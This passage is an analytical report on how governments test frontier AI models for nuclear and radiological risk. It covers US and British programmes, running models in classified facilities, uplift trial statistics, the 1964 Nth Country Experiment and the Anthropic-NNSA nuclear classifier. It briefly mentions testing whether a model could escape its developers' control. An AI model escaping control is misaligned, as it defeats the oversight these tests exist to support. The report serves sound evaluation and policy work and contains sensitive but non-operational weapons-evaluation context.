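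The bill has not become law. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Trump's order and the accord both rely on voluntary participation, although the accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law. A bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 proposed a federal AI framework that would temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but states have no nuclear weapons laboratories of their own to test the models, so only the federal government could make classified testing compulsory.

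### Energy or Commerce

The case for putting the programme in the Department of Energy is mostly practical. The department has the weapons scientists, the Q clearances, the secure computers and the authority over Restricted Data, and it has been testing models for nuclear risk since 2024. CAISI has to borrow all of this. Housing the programme in Energy would remove one set of negotiations between agencies for each new model, which matters if the whole evaluation has to fit into 30 days.

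The Hawley-Blumenthal programme would cover more than nuclear risks. It would also examine how likely a model is to escape its developers' control, a subject on which weapons designers have no special knowledge. The NSA knows more about hacking than the Department of Energy does, and much of the government's biological expertise is in the health agencies, though Energy's laboratories have some. The department would therefore also have to borrow experts from other agencies, and would need its own interagency taskforce like TRAINS.

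Secrecy is another worry, because the Department of Energy would probably classify more of the work than NIST would, including tests of hacking or loss of control that outside researchers could usefully check. As a measurement agency, NIST has good reasons to publish its methods so that others can repeat them. Some developers might also hesitate to give model weights to a weapons laboratory, although Anthropic sought out the NNSA.

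The Department of Energy would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be judging products that it was helping to build or wanted to use. NSPM-11 tells the Secretary of Energy to develop AI for national security missions under the department's Genesis Mission, including through partnerships with private companies. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until a 1974 law split it up. The Department of Commerce is only slightly better placed, because its job is to promote American business and it has made CAISI the AI industry's main point of contact in government.

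Congress could also make participation compulsory, as the Hawley-Blumenthal proposal would, but keep CAISI as developers' first point of contact. CAISI would then be required to send every model above a threshold to the NNSA for nuclear testing. That would restore the division of labour in Biden's memorandum and give it the force of law. On the evidence so far, this looks like the better arrangement, since the NNSA would grade the nuclear answers either way, and only the tests that need secrecy would have to take place there.

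### The British arrangement

Britain has a simpler arrangement, in which developers deal with one civilian institute, UK AISI, and the secret agencies support it. UK AISI has no statute of its own and is not a regulator. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several leading developers agreed with governments that state bodies should have a role in testing models before and after release, and the institute has since tested models with developers' consent. In July 2024 the government promised to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but UK AISI still has no power to require them to submit a model for testing.

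When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they announced that it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and with the national security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute's criminal misuse team works with the Home Office. The Atomic Weapons Establishment designs Britain's warheads, so UK AISI relies on another organisation for nuclear secrets, much as CAISI does. The main difference is that no public British instrument gives the head of GCHQ a formal role in determining which models the government should ask to see, as Trump gave the NSA's director.

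The weak point of the British system is that most leading developers are American. At some point in 2026 the Trump administration asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release. It has since reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The request and its withdrawal, like the testing itself, seem not to have needed a law. A British statute could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, but a developer could then launch elsewhere first, leaving UK AISI to test a model already in use in other countries.

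## Running a frontier model inside a cleared facility

A classified test requires bringing the developer's model together with questions the government keeps secret. The developer protects the model's weights because anyone who copied them would have the product. Either the testers work on the developer's computers, which limits what they may ask, or a copy of the model is moved to a secure facility, which takes time and requires the developer to trust other people with it.

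Officials tend to use the word "access" for several different arrangements. When the NSA's deputy director said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to every model, DiMolfetta pointed out that this could mean using a service the AI company controls, running a copy inside a government environment, or receiving a model for security testing.

### Where the model runs

The simplest arrangement is for a cleared scientist to use the model through an ordinary customer interface and ask only unclassified questions. The scientist can recognise a dangerous answer but must not record the grade on that computer. Following up is also difficult, because when the model makes an interesting mistake, the natural next question may give away the right answer. This arrangement is therefore better for screening a model than for finding the limits of its ability.

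Careful preparation can let people do more without access to secrets. For the nuclear classifier, the NNSA wrote its list of risk indicators at a classification level it could share with Anthropic. But NNSA staff had first spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, so the more open work depended on secret work.

A second possibility is a classified cloud, meaning data centres that a commercial company runs for the government and that security officials have approved for secrets. The developer's weights are loaded into this cloud, and the prompts stay there. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces Amazon's lead in this business to a partnership with the intelligence agencies in 2013. Anthropic benefited from that lead, using its own partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, as Axios reported. Scientific American reports that Claude was, by public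 accounts, the first large language model to operate inside classified systems, starting in late 2024, when the software company Palantir offered it on a platform approved up to Secret. The NNSA's top secret tests were already under way by then, so the claim presumably refers to regular use.

Developers now have more clouds to choose from. In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, published by the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The agreements cover Impact Level 6, which is for information up to Secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026), and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for more sensitive networks. Some of the companies were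 still finalising the details at the time, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026). In July, Constantin's *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (2026) reported that the cloud company CoreWeave would run its service inside data centres accredited as SCIFs.

A network used for nuclear evaluations of a model must be approved for the category of information involved as well as its classification level. Approval to hold Secret military plans, for example, does not cover Secret Restricted Data. The NNSA's new cloud is meant for Secret Restricted Data, which makes it better suited to nuclear evaluations than the Pentagon's networks.

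The laboratory can also install the weights on its own machines. It then controls the whole test, but it needs engineers who can run the model, and it gets updates only when someone brings them in. The laboratory can download an open-weight model after release. According to DiMolfetta, the White House told developers in August 2026 that its voluntary testing programme would not include open-weight models, so this option may matter more now.

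| Where the model runs | Who holds the weights | Who can read the prompts | What testers may ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | The developer | The testers and usually the developer | Unclassified questions only |
| Classified cloud | The cloud operator, under contract | The testers and any cleared company staff the government admits | Anything up to the level, and within the categories, approved for the cloud |
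| Laboratory's own machines | The laboratory | The laboratory's cleared staff and anyone it admits | Anything up to the level, and within the categories, approved for the machine |

### OpenAI's models on Venado

The best-documented installation on a laboratory's own hardware is at Los Alamos. On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, move Venado to a classified network, and share it with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) specified "o1 or another" model in the same series. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3.

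The laboratory was moving the entire machine during those seven months, so they don't show exactly how long it takes to install a model. It had planned from the start to make that move after a first year of unclassified research, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). The model, which nobody had named in January, arrived in August. The laboratory called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier.

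OpenAI's deployment on Venado shows that a company will let a weapons laboratory run its leading model on an isolated machine. Neither announcement explains how OpenAI protects its model weights there or what its staff may see.

Running a model for research is also different from testing it for danger. Los Alamos listed the study of plutonium ageing among Venado's uses. A scientist doing that work gives the model every helpful document and corrects its mistakes. A tester assessing how much the model would help a terrorist group has to withhold those documents, because the group would not have them. Good results on Venado could therefore overstate the public danger. They could also understate it, because scientists studying plutonium ageing have little reason to push the model towards a working weapon. Los Alamos also mentioned "effective guardrails against biological threats", which is closer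 to safety testing, but gave no details.

The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements are likewise for "lawful operational use". The distinction between using a model and evaluating it is less sharp for hacking. DiMolfetta, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the NSA has used a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks. If the model finds a way in, the agency learns something about the model's capabilities as well as about the network.

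### A test from request to shutdown

No agency has published a full record of a classified test, but official descriptions and the general rules for classified computer systems give a fair idea of the steps.

Suppose the NNSA wants to examine an unreleased model, and the developer already has a general agreement with the government. The two sides agree on which version the testers will get, which safeguards and tools it will have, and how long the testers can use it. They need to identify the version exactly, because a developer saves many versions of a model during training and may sell several under one name. Engineers can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. If anyone alters even one number in the file, the hash changes.

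The testers then need a computer with an authorisation to operate, which means an official has formally accepted the risk of running that system. Engineers check the model's files for malicious code and carry them in on a drive, or send them through a link that lets data travel only inwards. The drive generally stays inside because it could carry secrets out.

The laboratory's weapons scientists know which answers matter, but the developer's engineers know how to get the best out of the model. If none of those engineers has a Q clearance, the laboratory's staff must do the elicitation themselves from written instructions. When they get a poor answer, they cannot send the transcript to the company and ask what went wrong. Anthropic's experience with less restricted testing suggests this is a serious loss. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and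 UK AISI* (2025), the company gave government testers internal documents and was in contact with them daily during critical phases.

During the session, the scientists put their prepared questions to the model, follow up freely and grade the answers. The system stores the prompts and answers, and probably temporary files that nobody looks at. Staff treat all of it as classified at the system's level until a trained reviewer decides otherwise. The company would normally study such logs to improve its safeguards, but here it may receive only a short finding with the secret content removed.

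When the evaluation ends, the developer will want every copy of its weights destroyed, but the laboratory may want to keep one so that it can repeat the test. Asking a model questions does not change its weights, so a copy that was only queried contains no classified material from the test. But if the testers trained the copy further on classified material, it may contain some of that material and cannot be returned to the developer. Either way, the storage devices remain classified until staff wipe them by an approved method or destroy them. The agency must keep records of the test for as long as federal records rules require, which could be long after the developer has withdrawn the model from sale.

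### Testing the wrong thing

A well-run session can still mislead if the model on the secure machine differs from the one the public gets. The NNSA's early work with Anthropic shows how easily this can happen. The agency started with Claude 3 Sonnet, which was already on sale, and went on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had unveiled in June 2024, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded model, also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios reported on the pilot the next month but did not make clear which of the two the NNSA had.

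Testing before release has the opposite problem, because the developer may continue training the model after handing over a copy. Evaluators can check for changes by giving the tested and released versions the same unclassified questions. If the scores are close, the classified result probably still applies. If the released model does much better, evaluators should repeat the classified test.

Safeguards can also distort the result. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 dangerous questions and answers the other 10 correctly. Its score of 10% would mostly reflect its safeguards rather than its knowledge. If the same model got 80 right without safeguards, that score would better measure its ability, but it would not show what an ordinary user could obtain. Anthropic therefore gave the British and American institutes several configurations, from completely unprotected models to fully protected ones.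 A laboratory that receives only the weights may be unable to test the fully protected version, because some of the protection comes from separate classifiers and account checks that run on the company's servers. The company would have to supply those too.

Missing tools are harder to make up for. Frontier models now do much of their best work as agents that search the web and run code for hours, and an isolated network has no web access. The laboratory can load a library of published papers, but the choice of papers affects the score. Too few papers make the model appear weaker than it is, while adding internal laboratory reports makes it appear more dangerous than it would be in an outsider's hands.

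Long agent runs also need a lot of computing power, and on a shared machine the testers have to compete for it. Venado has 2,560 main AI chips, which researchers at three laboratories share. The NNSA (2026) has since announced plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which should ease the shortage if testers get time on them.

Finally, a company that serves a model from its own system can change it or cut it off in the middle of a test. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. His August article attributes the loss to a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls, which the administration later lifted. In NSPM-11, issued earlier that June, the White House had told agencies to ensure that no company could, without the government's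 approval, disable or materially alter an AI system their missions depend on. A model on loan for testing may not count as such a system, but testers have the same reason to want a copy that the company can't change or cut off.

### Spillage

Spillage is the security term for classified information ending up on a system not approved to hold it. The White House included spillage in NSPM-11's definition of AI incident response, but the public text contains no instructions for handling it.

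The risk is greatest when testers use the ordinary interface. If a tester types a classified detail by mistake, it may be in the developer's logs and backups within minutes. A human reviewer may also see it, because companies screen for dangerous nuclear conversations and a weapons scientist's account is unusually likely to be flagged. To remove the material, security officers have to tell uncleared engineers which conversation to delete, which suggests that it contained a secret.

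If a model's answer can be born secret, a tester could cause a spill without making a mistake, just by asking a harmless question. A spill could also happen in a classified cloud approved only for national security information, if the model produces Restricted Data. Developers can reduce the damage by switching off logging and human review for testers' accounts, but they then lose one way to notice a tester misusing the model.

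### Clearances and the release calendar

Few of the preparations for a classified test can be completed from scratch in the 30 days that the presidential order of June 2026 allows. In late 2024, a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, so even the 90 days in an earlier draft of the order would not have been enough for an engineer without one.

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) directed its AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days after their public release, and named authorisations to operate among the obstacles. Testing a model before release is more demanding, because it has to be running on a secure machine weeks earlier. Unclassified services lag too. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, and federal customers could use it through the company's government-approved service in August, according to DiMolfetta.

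The Department of War also set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. The board will help less with Restricted Data, because the Atomic Energy Act sets its basic protections. In 2026, officials were still working out how agencies can safely run commercial models on their most highly classified networks. The Decoder describes a joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking command, that is to assess this.

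Officials can do the slow work before there is a model to test. They can approve a computer in advance and try it out with an older model, so that only the weights are new when the 30 days begin. Biden's memorandum in effect assumed such preparation, since its 30-day deadline for the NNSA excluded the time it took to move the model in. Staff are harder to prepare, because they cannot get clearances just in case they are needed. A developer that wants a cleared engineer at the test may have to agree on the test with the government before it starts training the model.

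## Designing and scoring a nuclear or radiological test

In 1964 Livermore, then called the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, ran a secret test of this kind with physicists in place of the AI model. The laboratory wanted to know whether a country could design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. It gave the task to a few young physicists who had never worked on weapons, and its own experts judged the result. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because analysts of the time used "Nth country" to mean whichever country would get the bomb next.

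### The Nth Country Experiment

David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, started in May 1964, working half-time. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They spent about three person-years on the project, according to Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967). The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) says they had "little to no experience with nuclear physics". This is slightly overstated, since Dobson had learned some nuclear physics for his thesis and Selden had taken a one-semester course. But the laboratory did want people who knew little. Selden recalled offering all the nuclear knowledge he could at his interview, and finding it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little he had.

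The laboratory gave the physicists Q clearances because any design they produced would be "born secret," meaning classified from the moment it was created (National Security Archive, 2025), but told them to avoid classified information. They could ask a committee for calculations or for the likely outcome of an experiment, but only in writing, because they might have learned whether they were on the right track from a weapon designer's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions." They also recorded possible leaks, including the buildings they had entered and an odd paperweight in a colleague's office, which they took care not to ask about.

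The team finished its design in December 1966, and the laboratory "tested" it on paper the following April. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked the work with computer codes that the team did not have. Their figures differed from the team's, and they thought the team's confidence in its expected yield (the energy of the explosion) was unwarranted. The experiment's conclusion was still that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the weapon designer who edited the report, had told him the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". So whether the design passed could depend on whether the graders judged its ability to explode or the accuracy of its designers' predictions.

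Officials classified everything as Secret Restricted Data except the facts that the team had used only public sources and that it had succeeded. The National Security Archive obtained a redacted copy of the summary report in the 1990s, and in January 2025 it published an even more heavily redacted account of the briefings that Dobson and Selden gave afterwards. The government still withholds the main technical conclusions and the bibliography, even though the bibliography lists only publicly available material. The NNSA told a member of the public that it had found the team's full design report but that a declassification review would take "quite a long time", according to correspondence on MuckRock, a website for public records requests.

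The experiment covered only one part of building a bomb, because the team was instructed to assume that any material could be made into any shape, which excluded procurement and manufacturing. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The team also chose a harder type of weapon partly because it was a more interesting problem. Eby and Germain remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

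Livermore had in effect measured the baseline for an AI test, which is what people can do without a model. The baseline for this kind of team was already high, so a model could have added little to its chance of eventual success, but it might have saved much of the three person-years. A test that counts only successes therefore needs a realistic time limit, or it will fail to detect the benefit of a model that mainly speeds up the work.

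### Threat models, stages and baselines

A modern test starts with a threat model, which describes the user the testers are worried about and what that person knows, can afford and lacks. In October 2024, Anthropic was concerned about people with a basic scientific education, funding and up to a year to work, but no specialised expertise, according to text quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The RSP is the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), its rules for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has revised it repeatedly, and in March 2025 added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

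These two users call for different tests. A student may need the basic physics explained, while a state's engineers need help with a problem they have been unable to solve. A model could be a superb tutor and still be useless to the engineers. The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cover only chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic applied the same ones to Mythos 5.1, so it is unclear what level of nuclear ability would worry Anthropic now.

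Testers then divide the path to a weapon into stages, such as acquiring material, production, transport and avoiding detection. If each stage depends on the one before, the chance of completing the path is the product of the chances at each stage. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of five stages has about a 3% chance overall. A model that made one stage certain would double that to 6%, but a model that raised all five stages to 70% would bring it to 17%. A tester who looks only for a single alarming answer could therefore overlook the more dangerous model.

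Each stage needs its own questions or tasks, and multiple-choice questions take the least effort. For its o1 model, OpenAI used 222 such questions on nuclear engineering and non-proliferation, along with 87 harder ones that required calculations, connections between fields and tacit knowledge, which people normally acquire by doing the work. One nuclear security researcher at MIT wrote both sets, and OpenAI reported that o1 scored 70% on the harder one. Anyone can rerun a multiple-choice test on the next model and compare the scores, but a real project does not come with a list of answers to choose from. OpenAI also had experts question the model in free-form conversations about the steps of weapons development, which is closer to real use but much harder to grade consistently.

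Neither method shows whether the model would help someone more than the internet alone would. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual design for testing this, in which some participants have a language model and the internet, others have only the internet, and experts grade what both groups produce. Several organisations have run such trials in biology.

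The choice of baseline can decide the result. Anthropic's 2024 threshold compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, before AI answers had spread through the web. A developer could instead compare each new model with the previous one. If every model added 5 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success and the threshold for concern were 10, no model would ever cross it, even though six models would together have added 30 points. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it gets harder to reproduce every year because participants need the web as it was at the baseline date. It also attributes to a new model help that people could already get from an older one. Testers ideally need both comparisons, one to measure the total danger and one to measure what a particular release adds.

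Results also depend on elicitation, which in a trial with human participants is largely left to them. A novice may ask poor questions and give up after a vague reply, while a specialist would keep asking until the model gave a useful answer. Expert questioning therefore shows roughly the most a model can provide, and a trial with novices shows how much of that they actually get.

### Nuclear explosives and radiological devices

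A nuclear explosive gets its energy from a chain reaction in plutonium or enriched uranium. A radiological device, often called a dirty bomb, spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It could contaminate part of a city, whereas a nuclear explosive could destroy the city. Plutonium and enriched uranium are also harder to obtain because they are scarce and guarded, while hospitals and industry around the world use other strong radioactive sources. Governments are trying to reduce the number of these sources, and NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on Livermore credits the laboratory with promoting non-radioactive replacements.

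Most of the science behind a radiological device is public, so uncleared specialists can grade much of a radiological test. Weapon designers, who are scarce, are needed mainly for questions about nuclear explosives. This is one reason to score the two subjects separately. Another is that a combined score can hide which subjects a model is strong in. OpenAI's 222 questions ranged from reactor physics and the theft of materials to radiological devices and weapon design, so a model that was strong on reactors and weak on weapons could get the same total as a model with the opposite strengths.

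*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public study to measure nuclear and radiological uplift separately. Researchers from Amazon and Nemesys Insights recruited more than 500 non-experts to write chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack plans. In each area, one group of about 45 used a search engine and a second used an unreleased frontier model. A third group planned with the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the next. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed, and another expert joined them when their scores were far apart.

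| | Radiological part | Nuclear part |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' knowledge | At least one college course touching on radiation, but no completed degree in the field | No minimum, and at most two courses in nuclear science |
| Role they played | A lone attacker with $7,500 | A black-market smuggler with $75,000 |
| Goal of the plan | At least 100 casualties | Acquiring nuclear material and moving it across a border |
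| Instruction from the model rated expert-level or better | 68% | 26% |
| Graders' average estimate of successful delivery (lower of the two expert panels) | 23% | 8% |
| Material uplift | Yes | No |

To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model to write plans from scratch and when they used it to revise existing ones. Only the radiological part met this standard. Amazon then trained the model against the problems the study had found and updated its content filters. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test, the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

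The nuclear part of the study shows why good answers are weak evidence of uplift. The model gave expert-level instruction often enough to pass the study's 10% threshold for that measure, but the participants' plans did not improve enough to count as uplift. The participants may have been unable to use the advice, or they may have been able to find most of it with a search engine.

But the study does not rule out that the model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, because participants only had to plan a smuggling operation. A study of weapon design would also have needed different graders. In this study, decades of technical work at a reactor were enough to qualify someone as a nuclear expert, and running a reactor does not teach people to design bombs.

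The study also had no group that spent a second day revising its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from the extra time. The comparison between people who started with the model and people who started with the search engine does not have this problem.

### What a small trial can show

Written as a formula, uplift is a simple subtraction:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

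In an invented trial, 20 people attempt a task without the model and 4 succeed. Another 20 attempt it with the model and 9 succeed. The success rates are 20% and 45%, so the measured uplift is 25 percentage points. That looks alarming, but chance plays a large part in groups this small. The usual formula for the standard error of the difference gives

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.143

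Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 28 points, so the 95% interval runs from about minus 3 to plus 53 points. Given these results, the model could have had no effect or more than tripled the success rate.

How officials should respond to such a result depends on who has the burden of proof. The model passes if testers must show that uplift exists, because the interval includes zero, but it fails badly if the developer must show that uplift is below, say, 10 points. Gupta and colleagues required evidence of uplift, and made that standard harder to meet by correcting for the many comparisons they ran. This is standard scientific practice and avoids false alarms. For a nuclear weapon, however, missing a real effect is worse than a false alarm, and a safety case should not treat "no significant uplift" as proof that the uplift is small.

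A larger trial would narrow the interval. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 45%, testers need just over 50 people in each group. To detect a rise from 20% to 30%, they need about 290 in each. The larger trial would produce about 580 plans, and if each plan needs four gradings of two hours, the grading would take about 4,640 hours. Finishing within the 30 days of pre-release access under the president's 2026 order would occupy about 29 weapons scientists full-time.

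Participants are even harder to find than graders. People who attempt a realistic weapon design would need Q clearances for the same reason Livermore's physicists did, but most people who already have one are poor stand-ins for novices. Livermore solved this by clearing novices, but it needed only three, and nobody is going to clear 580.

A low success rate makes the results even harder to interpret. A realistic task may be so hard that none of the 20 people with the model complete it, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, using a one-sided 95% limit. Percentage points can also hide large relative changes in rare events. A model that raised the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would add less than one percentage point but make success ten times as likely.

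Grading mistakes also distort the result. Suppose the true success rates in the invented trial are 20% and 45%, but the graders recognise only 90% of the workable plans and wrongly pass 20% of the flawed ones. On average they would record rates of 34% and 51.5%, and the measured uplift would fall from 25 points to 17.5. If the model's polished prose led them to pass flawed plans more often in its group than in the other, they could instead overstate the uplift. Cleared graders would presumably make fewer such mistakes, although Livermore's experience suggests that even they can disagree about what counts as success.

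When a test has few participants, testers can learn more from them by having graders estimate each plan's chance of success, as they did for Gupta and colleagues, instead of marking it pass or fail. Testers can also study one stage at a time, or give novices an unclassified engineering problem of similar difficulty, though only someone with a clearance can judge whether the difficulty is similar. Asking the model more questions does little to make up for having few participants, because five hundred questions measure a model's knowledge quite precisely but don't show how much of it a person could use.

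### Whether fissile material is the real barrier

Some people think these tests address the wrong problem, because knowing how to build a bomb is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium. The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to proliferation. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company did not evaluate nuclear or radiological capabilities, and cites the strength of existing controls against proliferation.

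The objection is strong for terrorist groups seeking nuclear explosives. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of getting the material and a 20% chance of managing everything else, so its overall chance is 0.2%. If a model raised the 20% to 45%, the overall chance would rise only to 0.45%, though the harm would be so great that even a quarter of a percentage point might matter. For a state with a 90% chance of having the material, the same help would raise the overall chance from 18% to 40.5%. The material barrier therefore protects against some users much better than others, which is a reason to include states in the threat model.

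The Nth Country Experiment complicates this reply, since it suggests that a state can manage the basic design without AI. A model might be more useful for the work that the experiment's rules left out. The 1967 report estimated that the major expense would be producing the fissile material, in a plant that would cost about $60 million in the money of the time and employ several hundred people. Running such a plant takes a great deal of knowledge. A model that could supply some of it would weaken the material barrier, so testers cannot treat knowledge and material as entirely separate.

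A written answer may not be enough to pass on that knowledge. Frank told officials that most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer than a set of blueprints. But in his preface to the report, he regretted that the three physicists had lacked the "vital feedback process" of defending their ideas before a larger group of colleagues. A frontier model might provide that feedback, which a textbook can't. Testers could not detect this with multiple-choice questions, so they would have to watch people work with the model for weeks.

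The objection is weakest for radiological devices, because the radioactive material they need is much more widespread. This was also the only area where Gupta and colleagues found material uplift. They tested a model other than xAI's, about a year later, and nobody carried out any of the plans. Still, the result makes it hard to justify leaving radiological capabilities untested. A company with limited resources could reasonably leave tests of nuclear weapon design to the government and test radiological capabilities itself.

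### What the NNSA has published

Very little is public about the government's own methods. The Department of Energy says on its *AI* page that the NNSA leads the safety testing and "systematic evaluations" of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. In its December 2025 report on Livermore, the NNSA wrote that the laboratory's experts "helped shape a methodology that has transformed NNSA's understanding of AI-related risks", but it did not describe the methodology. The agency writes these reports to decide how much of its fee the laboratory's contractor has earned, so some praise is to be expected.

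The NNSA and the laboratories do not appear to have published a threat model, a list of stages, a baseline, a grading scheme or a threshold for concern. They also do not appear to have published the results or the number of questions and graders. The risk indicators that the NNSA gave Anthropic for its classifier presumably reflect some of these choices, but they do not seem to be public.

Outsiders do not know whether the NNSA has ever compared people who had a model with people who did not. Anthropic has described the agency's work on its models as red-teaming. Gupta and colleagues point out that red-teaming can prove that a dangerous capability exists but is not a stable basis for judging whether a model gives non-experts systematic uplift. If the NNSA only red-teams models, it can tell a developer that a model gave a dangerous answer, but it must estimate how much that answer would help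 an attacker. The agency could say whether it runs comparisons or only red-teams, and how many graders it uses, without revealing anything about how a weapon works.

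## The nuclear-query classifier built by Anthropic and the NNSA

The classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA announced in August 2025 appears to be the only product of the agency's AI testing with published performance figures. It flags dangerous nuclear conversations with Claude. It does not measure how much Claude knows about weapons or need to judge whether Claude's answers are correct, so the NNSA could help build it without giving Anthropic's engineers any weapon secrets.

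### How the classifier was built

Anthropic says it became the first frontier developer to work with the NNSA and the national laboratories on evaluation when the agency began testing Claude in April 2024. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that testing AI for nuclear and radiological risks was a national security imperative. Anthropic did not disclose the NNSA's findings, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

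After a year of red-teaming, the two sides began work on safeguards. Anthropic describes the process roughly as follows:

1. NNSA staff used what they had learned from red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, which separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.
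3. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some benign.
4. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier using the NNSA's comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

The secret knowledge affected the result when the NNSA chose the indicators and when it checked the labels. People can use an indicator without knowing the secret reason for it, but they still learn a little from being told that it matters. The NNSA presumably had to choose between precise indicators, which would make a better classifier, and broad ones, which would reveal less but cause more false alarms.

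Synthetic prompts also let Anthropic avoid giving its users' conversations to the NNSA. A company spokesperson cited privacy as the reason for generating prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Anthropic says these limits on sharing information were harder to deal with than the engineering.

It is unclear how separate the training and testing were. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both, but the company's account mentions them only for testing. If Anthropic kept adjusting the classifier until it did well on one set of prompts, its score on that set would overstate how well it handles new ones.

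### What the test figures mean

The test set contained more than 300 synthetic prompts. The classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones, and it labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It missed the other 5.2% of the harmful prompts. Axios first reported that these were harmless conversations the classifier had wrongly flagged, but later corrected the story.

Anthropic did not say how many prompts were harmful, but the number can be estimated from its figures. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the whole set. About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). In a set of 300, that would be about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 benign ones.

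With 220 prompts, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 91% to 97%, but this applies only to prompts like those in the test. Someone who disguises a weapons question as coursework, or spreads a project over many conversations, may be much harder to catch.

The 96% accuracy figure received the most attention but is the least useful of the three, because accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and benign prompts. A classifier that never flagged anything would have scored about 27% on this test, but it would be 99.999% accurate if only one in 100,000 real conversations were harmful.

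### Rare conversations and false alarms

Anthropic took the absence of false positives to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Eighty benign prompts are too few to support that. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of benign prompts, its chance of getting through 80 of them without a mistake is

(1 − *f*)^80

A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have a 92% chance of producing no false alarms on the test, and one with a rate of 1% would have a 45% chance. The chance falls to 5% at a rate of about 3.7%, so by the usual statistical standard the test rules out only higher rates.

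Because harmful conversations are so rare, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% could produce far more false flags than true ones. In a hypothetical set of 10 million conversations, 100 of them harmful, a classifier that detects 94.8% of the harmful ones would raise about 95 true flags. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would raise about 10,000 false flags, and a reviewer would have to read more than 100 flagged conversations to find each harmful one.

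| False-alarm rate | False flags in 10 million conversations | Share of flags that are true | Benign test prompts needed, all labelled correctly, to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370,000 | 1 in 3,900 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 106 | 3,000 |
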